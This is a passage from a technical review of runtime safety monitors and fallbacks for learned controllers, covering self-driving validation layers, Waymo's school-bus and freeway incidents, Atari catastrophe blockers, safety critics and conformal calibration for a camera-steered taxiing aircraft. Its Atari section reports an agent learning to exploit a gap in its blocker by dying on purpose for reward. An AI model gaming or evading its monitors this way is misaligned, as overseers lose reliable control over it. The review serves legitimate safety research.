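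Vitelli and colleagues trace most of the missed failures to the lack of a rule on lane boundaries and to how the layer handles uncertainty about what other road users will do. The layer approved trajectories that were each acceptable at the time, but together they left the vehicle in a position with no good options.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) require each driving maneuver to come with a second, fail-safe trajectory. The car begins the maneuver only if a verifier confirms that this second trajectory avoids every place the other road users could reach under worst-case assumptions. In a simulated test, the researchers deliberately made the lane-change maneuver too optimistic. The car moved in front of a fast vehicle and collided with it when there was no verifier, but with the verifier it slowed down and stayed in its lane until the other vehicle had passed.

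The test used a handcrafted scenario in simulation. Worst-case predictions would probably make a car more passive in dense traffic. If other road users break the verifier's assumptions, the last resort is an unchecked emergency stop. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that safety then depends mainly on those assumptions.

SafetyNet's rules depend on perception in the same way. The planner and the rules use the same list of road users, and the prediction program can only predict the movements of road users that perception has found. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner may steer toward the person and the collision check will approve the trajectory. The simulation could not reveal this kind of failure because its scenes consisted of recorded perception output, so a pedestrian missing from the recording was also missing from the simulated street. The 95% reduction therefore applies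 to planning mistakes when perception is correct.

### Validation layers in commercial vehicles

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has since described a similar arrangement. Its engineers write firm traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, into the system as "invariants," and the system learns the rest from expert drivers. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024) argues that developers who rely on a single network from sensors to steering will end up patching its output one failure at a time, and he expects the patches to become impossible to maintain. The argument promotes Aurora's own product, but the risk is real for any safety function built only from observed failures. Aurora's *AI Alignment* adds that the system proposes a broad set of possible behaviors and then ranks them, whereas SafetyNet looks for alternatives only after the planner's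 choice has failed.

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, also checks the output of its learned driver. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies the trajectories that a generative model produces. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop." These checks are close to SafetyNet's, but Waymo calls its layer AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it isn't simply a list of fixed rules. The description doesn't include how often the layer intervenes or how much passive driving it causes.

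The layer's independence may also be limited. In the 2025 account, the foundation model that supports the driver also produces the descriptions of objects and roads that the validation uses. A mistake by that model about what is on the road could therefore affect both the driver and the validation, even if each evaluates the trajectory separately.

When Waymo finds bad driving in its records, it mainly responds by retraining the driver. An automated critic flags the event, and the company generates better alternatives as training data, tests the revised driver in simulation and then releases it. Waymo uses this retraining alongside the runtime layer.

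Other companies rely more on the network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) says Tesla, Wayve and Waabi develop systems that go directly from sensor data to steering. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that such systems, used alone, could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favor Waymo, and considers the debate unsettled.

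### The school-bus recall

In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to students who were getting off.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. The system then began to classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Like these features, SafetyNet's collision check depends on predictions.

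Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed a recall in December. According to Waymo, the update changed priorities within the driving system so that it no longer put moving out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus. The recall report doesn't identify the fix as a separate safety function, so the case is only indirect evidence about runtime layers. The report doesn't mention the validation layer either. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal, so a check against traffic law should in principle have caught it. The layer may have lacked that rule, misjudged the bus's signals, or not yet been in use.

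The violations continued. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email NHTSA sent to Waymo on November 24, Topka (2025) cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district documented. Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to the district's letter, which The Robot Report covered.

An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the federal accident investigators' preliminary findings. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.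 The system had recognized a possible hazard and stopped, and the error was the worker's. The November fix concerned blocking priority vehicles and did not address that kind of error.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet determined whether the remedy was inadequate or what caused the later incidents.

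The count alone isn't enough to tell whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. Waymo's fleet was also driving more. Investigators would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the fix.

### Construction zones on freeways

A similar pattern appeared on California's freeways in 2026. After Waymo cars drove into construction zones in May, the company paused freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles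 barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite the corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no collisions or injuries. These accounts don't establish whether the corrections included a safety function.

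Despite these incidents, Nusca reports that, by Waymo's count, the company's cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But that average can stay good while a particular failure keeps recurring, especially one that rarely ends in a crash. Waymo has now paused driverless freeway rides in every city it serves. Like a declared operating limit, the pause prevents every incursion into a freeway construction zone, but it also rules out every driverless freeway trip, including those that would have been safe.

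## Atari agents and a learned blocker of catastrophic actions

O'Brien et al. and Vitelli et al. put safety functions around policies that had finished training. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry et al. put one around agents still learning to play Atari video games. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and gradually favoring those that earn more reward. Such an agent normally has to cause a catastrophe before it can learn to avoid it. The researchers wanted to prevent this, so they had a person block dangerous actions and then trained a network to take over.

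### From a human overseer to a network

The researchers defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. These outcomes count as harmful only because the researchers defined them that way, and moving the paddle near the bottom isn't a mistake in normal Pong. An agent can avoid all three at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognize danger but didn't have to play well.

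A researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then paused the game and trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions from the screen image and the proposed action. After that, the blocker took over without further training, and the agent continued to learn at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

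When the blocker intervened in Pong, it moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, it made the agent choose again, but always allowed the action it rated least dangerous so that the agent never got stuck.

A missed catastrophe would defeat the purpose of the experiment, while a false alarm only loses the agent a move. So the researchers set the blocker's threshold low enough to catch the catastrophes they had recorded, and accepted extra false alarms. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game. However, the Pong data contained only about 120 catastrophes. Even a blocker that catches all of 120 new examples could have a true miss rate of about 2.5%.

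### Catastrophes and scores

| Game | Without oversight | With the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | More than 10,000 catastrophes | 0 |
| Space Invaders | More than 10,000 catastrophes | 0 |
| Road Runner | 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Blocking didn't appear to reduce the agents' scores. The researchers compared the blocked agents with agents that received the same kind of penalty but could still carry out catastrophic actions. The blocked agents improved faster and earned more reward, although the other agents' penalties account for part of the gap. In Space Invaders, the blocker would prevent a player from shooting a slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it. The agent didn't seem to use this strategy, so losing it didn't lower the score, but a better player might have lost points.

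The penalized agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops seeing examples of one, and further training can erase what it learned. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted 0.012 catastrophes per game while it was learning. The rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers switched learning off, and to zero when they also made the agent always choose its preferred action. The blocker therefore had to stay in place while the agent was learning.

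The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### How learning finds the gaps

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The first version of the blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it, and the blocker did not classify this as dangerous.

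The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames of training.

This is a distribution shift caused by optimization. Let $E$ be the set of catastrophic state-action pairs that the blocker lets through. The rate of missed failures under a policy $\pi$ is

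$$m(\pi) = \sum_{(s,a)\in E} d_\pi(s,a)$$

where $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time steps in which the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. A test measures this rate for the policy as it is at the time. $E$ then stays the same, because the blocker is fixed, but each round of learning changes $d_\pi$. The agent pays a penalty for every catastrophe the blocker catches and keeps the full reward for every one it misses. If catastrophes pay better than safe play, learning therefore pushes the policy toward $E$. The agent doesn't need to know that a blocker exists. It only has to hit on one rewarding gap by chance.

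When harmful actions earn reward, optimization favors the ones a blocker fails to catch. A change in the weather may also expose a blocker's errors, but it doesn't select for them. *nearest unblocked*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes the general problem that when a penalty rules out the best option, the next-best may be a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. This helps explain why Pong was easier, since entering the forbidden zone earned no extra points and the zone looked the same whichever agent was playing. A fixed policy doesn't learn to exploit gaps in the detector around it, but the detector's interventions can still lead the machine into unfamiliar states.

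### The cost of labels

One remedy is to bring the human back whenever the agent reaches new situations, but this takes time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the total as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of frames watched per catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days. The safer an agent already is, the longer it takes to gather examples of its failures.

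Blocking can make it slower to collect the examples the blocker learns from. In Space Invaders, after being blocked at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and rarely reached the other two. The researchers estimated that labeling enough examples at those two barriers would take 70 hours, so they started some games in the middle or on the right instead.

The blocker still saved a lot of work. In a shorter conference version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report labeling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours. At that rate, watching all 5 million frames of training would take 500 hours, though the paper gives 125.

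Later work tries to use people's time better. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains the agent to request help when it needs it. After 5,000 steps, the agent performed about as well as one trained by a method with continuous human monitoring. But a rule for requesting help can miss a danger, and Saunders and colleagues point out that it must never miss one if the aim is zero catastrophes. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a model for robot manipulation that predicts how likely a human is to intervene at the next step. It keeps this prediction out of the reward so that the robot doesn't learn the operator's habits as if they were part of the task.

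### Safety critics

A blocker that imitates a person learns which actions the person would stop. A safety critic instead estimates the probability that an action will lead to harm later. It learns from records of which runs ended in harm, so nobody has to label individual actions. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with the equation

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

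$I(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is a failure, such as a fallen robot, and 0 otherwise. $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen next. The equation passes the risk of a failure back, step by step, to the actions that led to it. The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives distant failures less weight.

The policy draws several candidate actions, and the safety function rejects any whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The policy then picks from the rest, or takes the least risky action if all are rejected. In the experiments, this usually steadied the robot but kept it from earning much more reward in that run, so a possible harmful failure became a task failure.

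The discount also limits how far ahead the critic can warn of a failure. With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a failure certain to happen in seven steps has a value of $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, which is below the threshold, so the critic lets the action through. If the last chance to avoid harm comes seven or more steps before the failure, the trigger fires too late.

Training had two stages. In the first, the robot practiced an easier task in a setting where failures were acceptable, and the critic learned from them. In the second, the policy learned a harder task while the critic filtered its actions. All the experiments were simulated:

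- In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of runs while learning.
- A four-legged robot that had practiced at 0.3 meters per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as without the critic, and learned faster.
- A robot hand learning to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any other method tested, but performed the task less well than without the critic, which was too cautious.

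In the navigation task, the agent took the long way around the lava when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the policy's risk stays below the chosen level throughout the second stage, but only under assumptions that they don't claim hold in the experiments. The critic must be exact, a safe action must always exist, and the data from the first stage must cover every state and action that the policy meets in the second. A policy that keeps learning is likely to meet states or actions outside that data, as the Road Runner agent did.

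*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes such a failure with a simulated cart balancing a pole. The task policy moved toward states that the separate safety policy had rarely visited in training. The safety policy took over before anything had gone wrong, but the run still failed. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), a recent critic of this kind still classified a "non-negligible fraction" of unsafe actions as safe.

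*FAITH* (2026) keeps training the critic and the filter alongside the policy so that they can adapt to the new states it reaches. Its equivalence result holds only for a perfect filter, which the learned one approximates. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations in two tasks when using a filter with strict guarantees, and the final policies performed at least as well as those trained without it. This requires a filter permissive enough to leave good actions available.

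### Thresholds that adapt

The blocker and the critic both used one threshold throughout. If the policy or its environment changes, a threshold that was once a good compromise may become too loose or too strict.

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, used human feedback to adjust the threshold for stopping a simulated robot arm while it was learning. A network judged whether each step looked like an expert's, and the system initially stopped the arm after 20 steps in a row that did not. Each false alarm raised that number by 1 and each missed failure lowered it by 3, so it settles where false alarms are about three times as common as missed failures. The researchers chose this ratio because they considered a missed failure worse than a false alarm. The ratio controls only the balance between the two errors, so both could still be frequent.

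Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adapts the threshold without human feedback, in driving simulations where the traffic changes. The policy is fixed here, so the shift comes from the traffic. Each run has a budget $B$ for total risk, which the study measures mainly by how close the car comes to other vehicles. At time step $t$ the car may take an action only if its risk is at most

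$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t + \epsilon}\; g(d_t, \Delta_t)$$

$C_t$ is the risk used so far, $T$ is the length of the run, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The factor $g$ is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense ($d_t$) or its density is changing quickly ($\Delta_t$). Before any adjustment for traffic, a budget of 10 for 100 steps gives a starting limit of 0.1 per step. If the car has used half its budget after 20 steps, the limit falls to about 0.06. When an action exceeds the limit, the car takes the available action with the lowest predicted risk.

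Across four driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. Averaging the tasks for each level of change shows where the remaining collisions occurred:

| Change in traffic | Policy alone | With adaptive threshold | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.15% | 98% |
| Mild | 7.4% | 0.35% | 95% |
| Average | 9.8% | 1.3% | 87% |
| High | 8.2% | 1.0% | 88% |

The safety function helped at every level of change, but the collision rate with it was still roughly seven times higher under high change than under none. In the merging task under high change, it lowered the rate from 2.5% to 2.0%, a drop far smaller than the variation between runs. The study compares the adaptive threshold with no safety function, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from adapting. It also gives no reward figures. Tomashevskiy lists further limits: short training, few repetitions, simple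 measures of traffic, and an assumption that a safe fallback action always exists.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a companion study on the merging task, does include both comparisons. Its constraints also influence the policy's training.

| Constraints | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.1 | 177.6 |
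| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.5 |
| Adaptive | 1.55 | 109.7 |

Fixed constraints achieved 98% of the total reduction in violations and lowered reward by about 0.36 points for each violation avoided. Adapting the constraints removed two-thirds of the remaining violations, but lowered reward by about 3 points for each one. The method read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them and would sometimes be wrong.

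A third study, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), lets the policy learn while the threshold changes. The threshold tightens when traffic is forecast to change by more than the agent has previously recovered from. In the 1,000 steps after a change, violations fell from 6.9% of steps to 5.1% with this safety function, and to 4.4% when the agent also received a penalty during training. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, the violation rate was lowest with the safety function alone, at 3.1%, compared with 4.0% with both and 7.0% with neither.

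These figures are weak evidence about recovery from a single change, because the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step. A window of 1,000 steps would contain about 500 further changes. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows can include other changes and that the study lacks a full analysis of task performance.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that updates its model of the environment as the agent explores but keeps the threshold constant. The paper suggests starting with a permissive threshold to encourage exploration and tightening it later. Saunders and colleagues recommended the opposite order, because in their setting even the first catastrophe counted.

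## A camera-guided aircraft with a detector trained on mined failures

The Atari blocker learned from a person who watched the game for hours, and examples took longer to collect as catastrophes became rarer. A simulator can label the examples instead if the machine's position determines whether harm has occurred. Somil Bansal's group at the University of Southern California did this with a simulated aircraft that a neural network steers along a runway from camera images. In three studies between 2022 and 2024, the group found the situations where the fixed controller failed, trained a detector on camera images from those situations, and used it to trigger a fallback.

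### The controller

The controller, TaxiNet, comes from an experimental taxiing system that Boeing developed for a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. In the same program, Collins Aerospace used Boeing's platform to demonstrate a runtime monitor that intervened after a simulated defect in the learned component.

In the group's studies, a Cessna 208B taxis at a constant 5 meters per second in the flight simulator X-Plane, with a camera on its right wing. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline in meters, $\hat{p}_x$, and its heading error in degrees, $\hat{\theta}$. A fixed formula converts the two estimates into a turning rate:

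$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat{p}_x - 0.44\,\hat{\theta})$$

The minus signs make the aircraft steer back toward the centerline. Harm means leaving the runway, which happens 10 meters from the centerline on the main test runway, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State.

### Working backward from the runway's edge

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) wanted to find every state from which TaxiNet would take the aircraft off the runway. Each state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centerline, distance along the runway and heading. Control engineers call the set of states that lead off the runway the backward reachable tube.

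The obvious method is to simulate a run from each state. At about six seconds per run, the researchers estimated that this would take 67.5 days. They worked backward from the failures instead:

1. They divided each of the three quantities into 101 values, which gave a grid of about a million states.
2. They rendered the camera image at each state, passed it through the network and recorded the resulting steering command.
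3. They marked every state off the runway as a failure, then every state from which the recorded command leads to a failure a moment later, and so on back in time.

Written as an equation, the last step computes the closest the aircraft will come to the edge:

$$V(x,t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l\bigl(\zeta_x(\tau)\bigr)$$

$\zeta_x(\tau)$ is the aircraft's state at time $\tau$ if it starts from $x$ under TaxiNet. $l$ is the distance to the runway edge, and is negative once the aircraft has left the runway. The tube contains every state where $V$ is zero or less. The whole process took about 6.5 hours, because it needs only one image per state, while a simulated run needs a new image at every step.

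The tube is specific to this controller. A state inside it may still be in the safe set, because a better controller could keep the aircraft on the runway from there. To find which failures came from vision, Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for a hypothetical network that always estimates the position perfectly. That tube was smaller and lay entirely inside the real one. Errors in the real network's estimates cause the failures that start between the two tubes. The aircraft would still fail from states in the smaller tube with perfect estimates under this steering formula.

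The calculation also has a time limit, 10 seconds in the 2024 study, so a state from which the aircraft leaves the runway after 11 seconds counts as safe. Each state has only one image in a given light, whereas a real camera would produce some variation. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2026) addresses controllers with uncertain state estimates.

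Computing time for a grid grows quickly with the number of quantities. The same method took 6.5 days for an indoor robot with five quantities. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, therefore trained a network to approximate $V$ from about a million simulator samples, with time of day and cloud cover as extra inputs. This took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid. They expect the gap to widen for more complex machines.

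### A side marking mistaken for the centerline

At one point along the Grant County runway, the tube for the morning was unusually large on the right-hand side. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from there and found that the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centerline and steered toward it until the aircraft left the runway. To confirm the cause, they covered the marking in the images with a runway-colored patch, and the aircraft then taxied successfully.

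At night the aircraft was safe from the same starting point, because the marking was too dark to mislead the network. But darkness caused failures in other places, such as near the left edge, where the network could not detect the centerline properly and steered the aircraft off the runway from states that were safe in the morning. Banning night taxiing would not have prevented the first failure and would have ruled out many safe runs.

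Random testing would probably have found the side marking eventually, but the researchers needed an average of 145 random simulations to hit this failure once. They also had to look through the images themselves to work out what the failures had in common, because the tube shows where the controller fails but not why.

### Labels for the whole system

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, used the tubes to train a detector. They computed 12 tubes, one for each combination of three runways, morning or night, and clear or overcast skies. For each combination, they rendered images from 20,000 random states. An image got the label "failure" if its state was inside the tube and "safe" if it was outside, so the 240,000 images needed no human labeling. The detector is a standard image classifier trained further on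 these images. It takes one image at a time and estimates the probability that the image is a failure.

The detector learned some of the patterns that the researchers had found by hand. It flagged images with misleading markings or taken close to the runway's edge. On some runways it flagged a view by day but not the same view at night, when lights along the centerline help TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position.

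The group also tried a simpler way to label images, based on how wrong the network's estimates were, but large errors and dangerous states often did not coincide. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some states with large errors, probably because the rest of the system corrected the mistake along the way, while from other states a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Changing the error threshold did not remove the mismatch.

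Measuring the network's uncertainty did not work well either. The researchers trained five versions of TaxiNet and treated disagreement among them as a sign of failure. In some dangerous states all five agreed on a wrong answer, and in some safe states near the middle of the range they disagreed. The researchers show these mismatches on maps of the states but don't report recall for detectors trained on the alternative labels, so it is unclear how much better training on mined failures works.

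Checks on perception have the advantage of not needing a tube. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates the corners of a runway for a landing aircraft, and a monitor that tests whether the estimated corners fit the runway's known geometry. The monitor detects faulty estimates in flight without knowing the true position, but it can't determine whether a faulty estimate would cause harm.

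### Setting the threshold

The 2023 detector had no calibrated threshold. In the 2024 study, Chakraborty and colleagues added one using conformal prediction, a calibration method with a statistical guarantee.

In its basic form, the method limits the error rate over all images together. This is a weak promise for a safety function. If 10% of images are failures, a detector that is right 95% of the time could still miss half of them. The researchers therefore used the class-conditioned form, which looks only at failures:

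1. Set aside $n$ failure images that the detector has not seen in training.
2. Run the detector on each image $I$ to get its estimated probability of failure, $\sigma(I)$, and compute the score $s = 1 - \sigma(I)$. A high score means that the detector nearly missed the failure.
3. Choose the share of failures that the detector may miss, $\alpha$. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Call it $\hat{q}$.
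4. In operation, trigger the fallback whenever $\sigma(I) \ge 1 - \hat{q}$.

With 999 failure images and $\alpha = 0.005$, for example, $\hat{q}$ is the 995th score. If a new failure image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In at least 995 of them, the detector catches it. The guarantee is therefore

$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{failure}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

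The left-hand side is the detector's recall, the share of failure images it flags. The researchers aimed for 99.5%, which gave $\hat{q} = 0.981$, so the fallback starts whenever the estimated probability of failure reaches 1.9%, instead of the usual 50%.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that about $1/\alpha$ examples of failures are enough for a target miss rate of $\alpha$, so 30 dangerous situations suffice for a rate of 5%. Testing a fixed detector on 30 failures could not establish that rate with ordinary statistics, because even a detector that misses 5% of failures has about a 21% chance of catching all 30. Conformal prediction can use so few examples because its guarantee is weaker. The guaranteed rate is an average over many possible sets of calibration data, and the threshold from one small set may do worse.

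The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. Luo and colleagues point out that a system that always raises an alarm meets it trivially. The number of false alarms depends on how well the detector separates the two kinds of image and on what data go into it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, calibrated warning systems for a simulated quadcopter on 25 unsafe flights. All of them met the guaranteed miss rate, but the one that also used safe flights raised fewer false alarms.

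Finally, the guarantee applies to each failure separately, and the misses may be correlated. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but less so for a company with a large fleet, where many vehicles could miss a danger at once. The same issue arises within a single run of the taxiing aircraft, because the detector receives 25 images a second, and if it misses one failure image, it will probably miss the next, nearly identical one.

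### Calibrating on whole runs

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, avoided the problem of correlated images by taking at most one calibration example from each run. They also worked with an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane, but they used their own network, trained only on clear mornings, and the weather could turn to rain or snow during a run. They defined a perception fault as an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 meters in position, and used only the first moment a fault occurred in each run. Because separate runs are independent of each other, the guarantee covers the run as a whole.

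The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 more from the same mix of weather. The rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting. Even with the bound set at 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose perception had worked throughout. The fallback was to brake to a halt, and with the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

More than 80% of the stopped aircraft would otherwise have left the runway, and the rest would have been fine. The monitor rarely mistook good perception for bad, but it still made some needless stops because not every perception fault leads to harm. Each needless stop is a task failure, since the system cannot return to normal operation after an alarm.

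Sinha and colleagues also address the risk that the fallback itself may be dangerous. For example, a drone that loses its vision over a busy road should not land there. Like Spieker and colleagues' driving system, their controller therefore makes only moves that leave a safe fallback available. In one simulation, the drone slowed before a road and crossed only when it had found a path that would let it land on the far side.

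### New runways and evening light

The guarantee requires new failure images to resemble the calibration images. Specifically, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the combined set is equally likely. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the detector on images that did not meet this condition. All the test images were from the evening, while the training and calibration data included no evening images. Two of the five runways, at Newark and San Francisco, were also new.

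The table gives results under clear and overcast skies, in that order. Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector classified correctly.

| Runway | Recall before calibration (%) | Recall after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 98.8 / 96.5 | 99.5 / 98.3 | 95.3 / 96.9 | 90.5 / 94.8 |
| Atlanta | 99.4 / 99.2 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 98.8 | 94.3 / 97.9 |
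| Eielson, Alaska | 98.1 / 97.7 | 99.2 / 98.7 | 99.1 / 99.0 | 98.8 / 98.9 |
| Newark (new) | 95.3 / 96.7 | 98.1 / 98.8 | 94.9 / 95.0 | 89.0 / 91.1 |
| San Francisco (new) | 99.4 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 84.8 / 82.1 | 72.3 / 70.1 |
| Mean | 98.0 | 99.2 | 94.3 | 89.8 |

Calibration reduced the average share of missed failures from 2.0% to 0.8% but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. In five of the ten conditions, including three on runways the detector had been trained on, recall still fell short of the 99.5% that calibration was meant to guarantee. The detector missed 1.9% of failures at Newark under clear skies, almost four times the 0.5% target.

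The detector had the opposite problem at San Francisco, where it caught practically every failure but raised false alarms on almost 28% of all images under clear skies and 30% under overcast skies. A guarantee on recall does not limit false alarms. San Francisco was one of the detector's two best runways by recall, but it was also the runway where the detector would have interrupted the aircraft unnecessarily most often.

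The researchers then added images from the test conditions to the calibration data. Mean recall rose to the intended 99.5%, and mean accuracy fell to 87.3%. Newark under clear skies still reached only 98.7% recall, while San Francisco stayed at 99.9% and its accuracy dropped to 67.0% and 64.8%. This suggests that a single threshold covered all the runways. If so, the guarantee holds for the mixture of runways but not for each one. Recalibration also requires labeled failures from the new place. In this study they came from tubes computed for the test runways. The developers of a real aircraft would have those tubes only if they had already simulated the runway it was going to use. Sinha and colleagues' bound includes a term for the difference between calibration and operating conditions, but they note that nobody can bound that term tightly without further assumptions.

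The detector missed some failures because none of its training runways had yellow lines. On one test runway, yellow lines confused TaxiNet in much the same way as the side marking, and the detector often failed to flag these images. Calibration is a poor remedy for this, because it moves the threshold without changing how the detector ranks the images. If the detector gives a yellow-line image a low probability of failure, a threshold low enough to flag it will also flag every safe image with a higher probability.

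Other misses were near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels. These are harder to avoid but may matter less, since an aircraft just inside the boundary is only just on course to leave the runway.

### Satellite positioning and slowing down

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks. In the first, the aircraft switches to satellite positioning whenever the detector flags an image. The steering formula stays the same but receives the true position and heading with random noise, typically about 1 meter and 1 degree. This made the tube much smaller, and the aircraft can keep taxiing, so a false alarm causes little disruption. This fallback assumes that good positioning is available whenever the camera fails. If it were always available, the aircraft would hardly need the camera.

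The second fallback needs no extra sensor. Each flagged image reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 meters per second, and normal control resumes at the first safe image. If the detector keeps flagging images, the aircraft eventually stops. Because turning rate doesn't depend on speed in this model, a slower aircraft also turns more tightly and has a better chance of getting back to the centerline.

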